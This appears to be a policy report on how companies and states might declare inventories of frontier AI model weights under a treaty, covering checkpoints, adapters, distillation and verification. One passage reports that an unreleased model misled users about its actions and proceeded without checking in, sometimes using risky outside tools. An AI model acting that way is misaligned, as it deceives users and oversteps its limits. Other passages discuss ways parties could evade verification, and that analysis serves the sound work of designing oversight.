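# Declaring national and corporate inventories of frontier model weights under an AI agreement

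## What an inventory of model weights is and why an agreement would ask for one

An inventory of model weights is a list of the trained AI models that a company or a state holds as computer files, with some facts about each one. An international agreement on AI could require its members to submit such lists to a body that checks compliance. Each formal submission is called a declaration. The first, called the baseline declaration, covers everything a party holds on the day the agreement takes effect. No publicly known agreement in force between states imposes this duty, so any account of how it would work relies on proposals and on comparisons with treaties on other subjects.

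### Weights, checkpoints and copies

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Developers start with more or less random numbers, run large amounts of text and other data through the program, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers a little after each batch so that the outputs improve. This process is called training, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model on suitable chips without the developer's help or knowledge.

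Training a large model can take months, and machines fail, so developers save the weights at intervals. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. A copy is a second file with exactly the same weights, such as a backup or the file a data centre loads to serve customers. Training existing weights further produces a fine-tuned variant, whose weights differ from the original's even when its behaviour is nearly the same. One product name can therefore refer to many files, and the length of an inventory depends heavily on the legal test for when a changed model counts as a new one.

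The files are small for what they contain. Their size is the number of parameters times the bytes that each parameter takes up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights in current models at hundreds of billions to trillions. For a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the sum is

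10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes (TB),

which fits on one ordinary drive of the kind that shops sell for home backups. Storing each number less precisely, at one byte, halves that. A checkpoint from which training can resume is usually several times larger, because it also holds the training procedure's working values, but a few drives would still do. Sending 2 TB over a link of 25 gigabits per second, a speed found in data centres and hardly anywhere else, takes 640 seconds. Over a good office connection of one gigabit per second it takes about four and a half hours.

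Producing the weights takes a large amount of computation, usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer. Rules tend to define a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) by the total FLOP used to train it. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, AI chips from Nvidia that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that many models already exceed. Developers who want to finish in weeks or months use thousands of chips, in buildings whose size and power draw reveal them. The finished weights, however, fit on a drive small enough for a coat pocket, which causes most of the difficulty in declaring them.

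### From company to state to verifier

Treaties bind states, but companies develop and hold most frontier models, so a declaration would have to be made in stages. A company would compile its inventory and file it with its own government under domestic law. The government would add whatever its ministries, laboratories and armed forces hold, and submit a national declaration. As the declarant, the state would be answerable for its companies' mistakes as well as its own. The verifier, which might be an international body or another party's inspectors, would then check the declaration. States have passed treaty duties on to private firms before. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law and the Commerce Department regulations that brought American companies into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

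Entries can go missing at either stage. A company may hide a model from its government, or may have lost track of an old checkpoint. An honest government can then help the verifier by using search warrants and tax records. If the government wants the model left out, those powers don't help the verifier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their scheme for locating chips, which they say may not give sufficient assurance if a country purposefully undermines its own domestic effort.

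A verifier can check any declaration for correctness and completeness, two terms that come from nuclear inspection. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the rule requires. If a company holds forty files that fall under the rule and accurately declares thirty-eight of them, its declaration is correct but incomplete. If it declares all forty and adds a model that it never trained, the declaration is complete but incorrect.

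Correctness and completeness also have to be checked differently. An inspector can finish checking correctness by asking to see each item on the list. However many entries match, this can't show that the list is complete, because an undeclared model has no entry. A verifier can only look where an undeclared model would leave traces, for instance by comparing the declaration with records of what large chip clusters were doing (compute accounting). Finding one undeclared file would show that the declaration is incomplete, while finding none would only make the verifier more confident that it is complete.

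### What the list would be for

How much an omission matters depends on the purpose of the list.

Under a freeze, the parties agree to train no more models above some size but may keep running those they have. An inspector who finds a large model a year later needs to know whether it predates the freeze. A dated baseline inventory shows this, provided that its entries identify the weights themselves and not just a product name. The inventory is useful even if it is incomplete. If any unlisted frontier model counts as new, a party that omits a model can never openly use it again, which gives it a reason to list what it has. Parties have more incentive to pad the list with models that do not exist yet, so that they can train them later and pass them off as old. A freeze therefore depends more on the accuracy of the entries than on the completeness of the list, though a state content to run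 a model in secret would lose little by omitting it.

An agreement might also use the list to decide what its parties must secure. Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the whole cost of training, so parties could owe each other a minimum standard of protection for every frontier model. Even an incomplete list of models would help with this, because better protection for thirty models is an improvement even if thirty-five exist. But the record of where each model's copies are stored has to be complete, since a thief needs only one copy.

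An omission from the inventory does less damage when the agreement limits how models are used. If the parties may run certain models only in monitored data centres, or only for certain jobs, inspectors can spot an unlisted model by comparing what is running there with the inventory. The damage then depends on how much anyone can do with the missing model on unmonitored chips. That may not be much for a model that needs a large cluster to serve many users, but it would be more for one that can do harm from a single server.

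Deletion is the one use of an inventory that requires a complete list. A state that agrees to scrap thirteen warheads and secretly keeps one has only that warhead, but if one of a model's thirteen copies survives, its owner still has the model and can replace the other twelve the same day. If a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, deletion isn't achievable, because no declaration by companies or states could cover all the copies.

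### Chips, training runs and weights in a draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the full text of a possible agreement that includes a demanding system of declarations. MIRI is a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability until it is safe. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would receive the declarations.

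The main inventory in the draft lists chips. Under Article V, each party has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to submit a register of every chip cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. The register gives the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and how the chips are connected. Parties must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body has arranged for certification of its destruction. Scher and colleagues point to an earlier example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties supplied inventories of their capital ships, with tonnage, and agreed to notify each other when they replaced one.

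Some of this would carry over easily to weights. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, could serve as a serial number. The notice of transfer works poorly for weights, because sending a file to another site, unlike moving a chip, leaves a copy at the first.

Article IV deals with training runs, and sorts them by the computing they use:

| Training run | Rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
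|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before the start; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which includes any further training of a model older than the agreement | Ban |

The report on a monitored run must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body may also request checkpoints of the model, including the finished one. This lets the body examine weights, but only one run at a time and only for new training. Neither Article IV nor Article V contains a register of the weights that parties already store.

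Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Because developers have released the weights of many of these models openly, they consider it infeasible to stop people from using them, and aim instead to prevent large modifications through the 10²³ FLOP limit. They want to stop training before anyone has built a model that is dangerous merely to run. As of August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. If that is right, existing weights are tolerable, and it makes sense to focus inspections on chips, which are expensive, specialised and comparatively hard to hide.

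That judgement could become outdated, however. The paper accepts that controls on training alone no longer suffice once a model could cause catastrophe just by running. If an agreement were reached later, more capable models would already exist, and it would matter more who holds which weights.

The draft also seems to need some list of old weights. It allows parties to keep running models that predate the agreement but puts a tighter limit on training them further. To apply those rules, an inspector must be able to tell an old model from one trained recently on unregistered chips. The draft relies mainly on chip monitoring to prevent such training. A baseline declaration of weights would provide an independent check and take much less work than finding and guarding every cluster.

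### How far governments have got

Governments have not come close to an agreement of this kind. China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). According to the White House, they also agreed to hold another dialogue by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said the task of that dialogue was to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI".

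That wording appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which also quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, on what the channel leaves open. He asked whether the text defines an "incident", and his first example was a stolen model. His question also bears on an inventory, since a government can hardly warn another about a stolen model unless somebody knows which weights were stored at the site.

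Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). China pledged greater cooperation on AI in its readout, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.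 It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November held its own session.

In the United States, companies that signed an accord with the administration have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones the article lists concern safety controls, not which model weights the companies hold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariffs to be the unfinished business.

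## Which checkpoints, copies and fine-tuned variants to list

Governments would have to agree on what counts as one entry before they could exchange inventories of model weights. Depending on that choice, the developer in the example below could truthfully declare one model, about a thousand sets of weights or more than 170,000 files.

### What one training project leaves on disk

Suppose a developer trains a one-trillion-parameter model for 100 days, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training program saves a checkpoint every six hours, because saving more often would slow training. These numbers are illustrative.

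Besides the weights, each checkpoint holds the working values of the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. The optimiser usually keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent corrections and one of their squares. It also keeps a more precise version of each weight, because many corrections are so small that they would vanish in the rounding of a two-byte number. In a common set-up this comes to

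2 bytes (working weight) + 4 (precise weight) + 4 + 4 (running averages) = 14 bytes per parameter,

or 14 TB for the whole model. Over 100 days the program saves 400 checkpoints, which would fill 5,600 TB. The developer has no use for most of these, so it keeps one for every five days of training, 20 in all, and overwrites the rest.

Engineers export the final base model from the last checkpoint at two bytes per parameter, without the optimiser's extra numbers, so it takes up 2 TB. A base model continues text well but is awkward to use, so in post-training the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, then lets it attempt tasks and reinforces whatever worked. Staff try many recipes, save 30 versions and release three. They also compress each of the three twice, rounding every weight to one byte and then to half a byte, so the models run on fewer chips.

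Some customers want their own version of the model. Retraining a trillion parameters for each would be wasteful, so the developer makes adapters, which leave the model's weights unchanged and store a compact correction to them. Most of the weights are in large tables. A table of 10,000 rows by 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers, and a full table of corrections would be just as big. An adapter instead stores two thin tables, one of 10,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 10,000, whose product is a full-size table. Together they hold 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% of the original. At that rate, an adapter for the whole model has 3.2 billion numbers and takes up 6.4 gigabytes (GB).

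Engineers can also merge two variants without any training by averaging their weights. A weighted average needs about three operations per parameter, or 3 × 10¹² FLOP for this model, which is one ten-trillionth of the compute used to train the base model. Developers try this because the merged model is sometimes better than either original.

| What the developer stores | Number | Size of each | Total |
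|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from the main training run | 20 | 14 TB | 280 TB |
| Final base model | 1 | 2 TB | 2 TB |
| Post-trained versions | 30 | 2 TB | 60 TB |
| Compressed versions | 6 | 1 TB or 0.5 TB | 4.5 TB |
| Merged models | 10 | 2 TB | 20 TB |
| Customers' adapters | 1,000 | 6.4 GB | 6.4 TB |
| Copies loaded on servers for customers | 500 | 1 TB | 500 TB |

More than half of the 873 TB is copies of three sets of weights. The thousand adapters, which account for most of the variety, would together fit in less than half the space of one checkpoint.

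### Files, sets of weights and families

A list of files would make a poor inventory. Engineers usually split a large model into several files. If they split everything in the table into 5 GB pieces and left the adapters whole, the developer would have about 174,000 files. Splitting the same weights into pieces of another size would change every file and its hash without changing any parameters. Developers also add and remove copies on servers as demand changes, so a list of files would be out of date before anyone filed it. Under an agreement about securing weights, inspectors do need to know where the copies are, but a list of approved sites would give them nearly as much information as a list of files and would change far less often.

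Listing each distinct set of weights once removes the copies and leaves the developer with 67 full sets and 1,000 adapters. But "distinct" is hard to define. The last checkpoint stores each weight in four bytes, and the exported base model stores it in two. To a user they are the same model, but rounding has changed the numbers, so a bit-for-bit comparison would count two. Merging makes this worse because two variants can be averaged half and half, 51 to 49, or in any other proportion, and each blend is a new set of weights that takes very little computation to make. A company that wanted to overwhelm an inspector could produce thousands of entries this way in an afternoon.

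The broadest unit is the family, meaning everything that descends from one main training run. Here the developer has one family. A list of families is short and changes only when somebody starts another large run, which is the event inspectors have the best chance of noticing from outside. But a single entry could cover a useless half-trained checkpoint, a customer-service model and a version trained to break into computer networks.

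Under a rule that covered only final models, a developer could delete the final model as agreed and keep a checkpoint saved one step earlier. If the run had 500,000 steps, the missing step would account for 0.0002% of it, and no practical test of ability would tell the two models apart. Listing every distinct set of weights closes this gap, but it also adds old checkpoints to the list. A compute threshold can exclude some of them. If the agreement covered only weights trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the run in the example would cross the threshold on its 34th day, and 14 of the 20 checkpoints would go on the list.

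For security purposes, a compressed version of a model has at least as strong a case for an entry as any other version. Its weights differ from the original's, and nobody can recover the exact original from them, but a thief would still get most of the model's ability in a quarter of the space. At half a byte per parameter, the example model takes up 0.5 TB, which fits on a camera memory card. A rule that exempted compressed versions as by-products of a listed model would leave out the files that are easiest to smuggle.

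Adapters are harder to classify. An adapter is small and does nothing on its own, so a rule that covers only working models would leave it out, as would a minimum file size. But its owner can add its corrections to the base model's weights to get a full 2 TB variant, then delete the variant and keep the adapter. The same model could therefore move in and out of the inventory depending on how its owner stores it. It seems more sensible to record adapters under the model they modify, perhaps only as a number, with separate entries for any that add a capability the agreement restricts. Deleting every copy of the base model would then disable all its adapters. This reasoning fails if the base model is public, because the adapter is then the only part its owner needs to hide.

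No single unit works for all of these cases. A two-level entry would work better, with the model family at the top and each full set of weights above the threshold listed below it, including compressed versions. Merges and adapters could be reported only as counts, except for those that exceed some capability level. The developer in the example would then have about 50 lines under one heading, which an inspector could read in an hour. The locations of copies would go in a separate record.

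### Models that nobody outside has seen

A list based on product names would miss some of a company's most capable weights. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and handled complex jobs without help. But in internal tests, it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without checking with them, at times using outside tools when that could be risky.

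Cancelling a model's release doesn't delete its weights. OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), relaying reporting by The Wall Street Journal, adds that this would involve further rounds of reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI plans to study the root causes of the model's behaviour. To learn why the model misled people, researchers would presumably have to keep the version that did so. OpenAI therefore probably holds at least two sets of weights from this project that no customer has used, the base model and the version that misled people, and expects to make more from the base model.

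The company also applies different standards to internal development and public release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement carried by Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* that development has to be safe inside the company too, but that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. That is a reasonable policy for a company, but it matters to a verifier because the unreleased models may include those their developer considers least fit for public use.

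An inventory of families would include GPT-6.1 Astra from the start, and later models built on its base would join the same entry. It is not clear from the reporting whether GPT-6.1 Astra shares a base with GPT-6 Astra. If it does, a declaration that listed only "the GPT-6 Astra family" would be complete at the family level, but outsiders would learn of the shelved version only from the second level of the entry.

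Under a freeze that treated unlisted models as new, OpenAI would want to list the base model because the company hopes to build on it. An agreement to delete dangerous models would instead give OpenAI a reason to leave it off the list, because an unreleased model has no customers who would notice that it still existed.

Unfinished training runs raise a similar problem. In the same month, OpenAI temporarily halted the training of some of its most advanced models after security incidents, InfoCity reports. A halted run has a latest checkpoint but no final model, and if the developer saved the optimiser's state with the weights, it can resume training months later. If an agreement took effect during such a pause and covered only finished models, the checkpoint would be left out of the baseline declaration, even though it might be more capable than any model listed. The drafters could avoid this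 by applying the threshold to the computing used so far, whether or not the developer considers the model finished.

### How EU law separates one model from the next

Regulators in the European Union have already had to decide what counts as one model. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, the companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and adds further duties for models that pose what it calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

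In the guidelines, the Commission concedes that compression, merging and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) make it difficult to say where a model begins and ends, so it defines a model very broadly. Under its definition, a model begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later does with the model, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, both before and after release. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), interprets this to mean that later work by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing it takes.

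If an outside firm modifies a model using more than a third of the computing that went into training the original, it becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties for the changes. The one-third figure is an indicator of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying test. The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because the same modification, made with the same data, takes more computing on a larger model.

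When a firm does not know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For the example model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 10²⁵. The rules then give these results:

| Change to the example model | Made by | Result under the guidelines |
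|---|---|---|
| Further training with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The original developer | Same model |
| Further training with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | An outside firm | The firm becomes a provider |
| Further training with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | An outside firm that knows the original's computing | No new provider |
| Further training with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | An outside firm that cannot know or estimate it | The firm becomes a provider |
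| Compression or merging | Anyone | No new provider on the computing test |

All the developer's own sets of weights, from the earliest checkpoint to the last merge, are legally one model, and customers' adapters don't change this. The Commission says that who modified a model must be judged case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes through the developer's online service. Whether the developer or the customer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuning would use far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

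Two of the comparisons in the table would be odd in an inventory. The same weights can count as a continuation of the old model or as somebody else's responsibility, depending on who ran the training. A firm can also cross the threshold because it lacks information that another firm has. Both results are acceptable in a law meant to decide which company must write the documentation and manage the risks. The Commission justifies the one-third test by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do, so the modifier should be responsible for it. A treaty verifier would care more about whether a model exists and what it can do than about who is responsible for it.

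For that purpose, a third of the original model's training compute is a very high bar. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says openly that most fine-tuning will fall below it, which is intended to spare developers who build on existing models. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the bar today. But a modification that uses little compute can matter a great deal. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less compute than teaching it the subject in the first place. Under the wording of the broader test, such a change might well count as a significant change in systemic risk, even though it would fall below the one-third threshold. Several modest changes can also add up. If three firms in turn each train a model further with 30% of its original training compute, they add 90% in total, though no single step exceeds a third.

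Scher and colleagues propose a far lower threshold, a flat limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. They estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the EU, an outside firm could use about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify that model before becoming a provider, about 17 times what their draft would allow. An inventory could reasonably set its threshold nearer the lower figure, since crossing it would only require a company to list the model and wouldn't forbid the training.

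Unreleased models are the larger gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model for internal processes that are essential to a service it sells. That might cover a model that writes much of a company's software, but probably not one that only its researchers test. On this reading, GPT-6.1 Astra could remain outside the rules while OpenAI only studies it. If OpenAI later sold a model built on the same base in the EU, the shelved version would, in retrospect, have been part of that product's lifecycle.

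The Commission's starting point would still be useful in a treaty because it counts a model from the first day of the large run, which avoids any argument about when training is finished. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training starts. The notification must include an estimate of the total computing used, to two significant figures, and an explanation of the method. The notification would work well as the heading for a family of models, but it would not help an inspector match a file on a disk to the model it describes, because two unrelated models can easily have used the same amount of computing.

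### Published weights

Everyone who downloads a model's published weights gets an identical copy, so a shared register could list the model once, with its hash, and no party would need to declare that it holds the model. Anyone who found a copy could check it against the register.

Nobody could count the copies of a downloadable model. A website can record a file's downloads, but one company may download it once and install it on a thousand servers, while another's automated testing system downloads it every night. People also share models on physical drives or over private networks, and no website records those transfers.

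Open licences rule out most of the conditions that might have helped track a published model. To count as free and open-source under the AI Act, a licence must let anyone obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on. The developer may ask for credit, or require people who distribute a modified version to do so on similar terms, but the second requirement doesn't apply to a firm that keeps its modified version to itself. If the licence doesn't require similar terms, the firm can even sell its version as a closed product.

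Developers could at least record who downloads a model from them directly, though the record wouldn't cover copies that those users pass on. The European Commission allows developers to verify users as a safety measure. But if they require personal data for any purpose beyond the model's security, the Commission treats that like charging a price, and they lose the exemptions for open models. Those exemptions don't cover systemic-risk models anyway, so the developer of a frontier model wouldn't lose any by keeping such a record.

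Modified versions of published models are even harder to inventory, because an adapter takes little computing to make and doesn't have to be published. If every party had to declare every variant on its territory, governments would have to search students' laptops for files of little concern. A more realistic rule would be to list each published model once and require parties to declare only the derivatives that a company or agency used more than a set amount of computing to make.

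Under that rule, a verifier would have to accept that finding an unlisted set of weights that closely resembles a published model proves very little, because harmless variants are so common. A state that had secretly trained a dangerous version could claim it was a hobbyist's experiment. Lineage tests might show which published model it came from, but would not by themselves show how much computing went into changing it.

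Counting copies is much easier before publication, while the developer still decides who receives the weights. *Policy Approaches*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, sets out ways to restrict the most capable open models. These include licences for firms that receive weights, and staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually as it learns about the risks. Either could produce a list of holders that a government could use for its declaration. NTIA also warns that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to build such models don't restrict them similarly. It lists slower research and less outside scrutiny of AI models among the drawbacks of restriction.

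Months may pass between the day governments sign an international agreement and the day the baseline declaration is due. In that time, a company that expected to have to delete a model could publish its weights, after which no government could carry out the deletion. If the agreement provides for deletion, its ban on publishing those models would therefore have to start on the day of signature.

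## Whether to list models trained on another model's outputs

A company could delete every copy of a model and still keep much of its ability in a second model with entirely different weights. Developers make such models by distillation, in which they train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Unlike a fine-tuned variant of the teacher, a student can start from anyone's weights or from random numbers. An inspector therefore can't trace the student from the teacher's hash, even with a full record of the teacher's copies.

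### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with images and speech, but their method applies equally to tokens. They convert the teacher's scores v with the formula

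pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three tokens score 6, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%, and at T = 4 they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The higher temperature brings out the teacher's ranking of the unlikely options, which holds much of the information about how it generalises. An image model may be nearly certain that a picture shows a BMW, for instance, and still rate a garbage truck as far more likely than a carrot.

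The student processes the same inputs and produces its own probabilities q. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = w · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) · (−log q_c).

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at the same high temperature. The second rewards the student for giving the correct answer, c, at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a much lower weight on the second part. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

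"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes training a small network on a large one's outputs to recognise handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images, and the smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training images. After a single number that made it too reluctant to answer "3" was corrected, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

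Only someone with the teacher's weights, or an unusually generous interface, can get the full probabilities. An outsider usually gets text, and a simpler method is enough for that. The outsider sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to predict them token by token:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. Developers use the same loss to train on human writing, so they need no special software. Each example carries less information than a full set of probabilities, because the text shows which token the teacher chose but not how close the others came.

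Hinton and colleagues suggested that people had been slow to explore distillation because they equated a model's knowledge with its parameter values. They thought it better to view that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. An inventory of weights is based on the first view.

### DeepSeek's students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that works through problems step by step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores of 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train much smaller models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion, on about 800,000 samples.

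DeepSeek reported that these students did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter student, with about a twentieth of R1's parameters, reportedly beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several standard tests, as *AraReasoner* (2025) notes. Newer models have long since overtaken all of them, but the students' weights are still in use. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), published twenty months after the students' release, describes experiments on five of them.

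An inventory that groups models by their starting weights would list the models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs under Alibaba and Meta, which developed those weights. DeepSeek's names for these models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, include the names of both the teacher and the starting model, and a declaration could also list both.

DeepSeek openly trained student models on R1's outputs, but R1's own base model may have learned from another company's models unintentionally. DeepSeek trained that base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which it says came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

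### The accusations of 2026

American companies say their Chinese rivals have also distilled their models on purpose, through public interfaces. In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had traced this activity through internet addresses, account data and reports from other companies, and that in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed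 reported the story.

By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts ranging from over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days for Xiaomi to over 151 million between May and July for Alibaba. Even the lowest count is half the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its student models. Anthropic also says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

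Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't easily check its claims because it holds the logs. The logs are good evidence of what Claude wrote and for which accounts, but weaker evidence of what a laboratory later trained on. Some of the exchanges had other uses, such as grading answers or cleaning data.

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six firms, called distillation the core of their strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Some of the detail is doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025,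 months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It called distillation a neutral method that companies use worldwide and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. It also said American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models. One possible example is Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Inkling's early training data came partly from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did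 not immediately respond to questions for AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

A duty to name a model's teacher would bring this dispute into the inventory. A Chinese company that listed Claude as the teacher would be admitting that it broke Anthropic's terms of use, and its government would be contradicting its own public position. The admission could also lead to penalties. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recalls that some American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Drafters who want honest entries would probably have to agree that no party may use them as grounds for sanctions or lawsuits.

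### Why the list might include students

The case for listing student models (those trained on another model's outputs) is strongest under a freeze, because anyone can use a permitted teacher model to make small models more capable. The distillation itself can easily stay below 10²² FLOP, the level at which reporting starts in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Students can also undermine deletion, since a party could destroy the teacher in front of inspectors and keep the student.

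How much ability carries over is less certain. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the accused laboratories collected. It also says a student can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when its training exchanges contain little about either, without inheriting the teacher's safeguards. The report gives no figures for this, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion. The experiment with the missing 3s makes it plausible that a student can learn something its examples never showed, but it tested only digit recognition, which is far simpler than designing a pathogen.

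One objection to listing these models is that a student shares no weights with its teacher. Tests that trace descent by comparing weights would connect DeepSeek's students to Qwen and Llama but not to R1, whose outputs they were trained on. The only evidence of that link may be in the training data, which the developer can delete.

The teacher's owner may also not know that the student exists. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so the requests had come from users with no visible link to SenseTime. Even the student's developer can misidentify the teacher. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and returned the answers as Kimi's. A firm that trained on those answers would name Kimi as the teacher in good faith.

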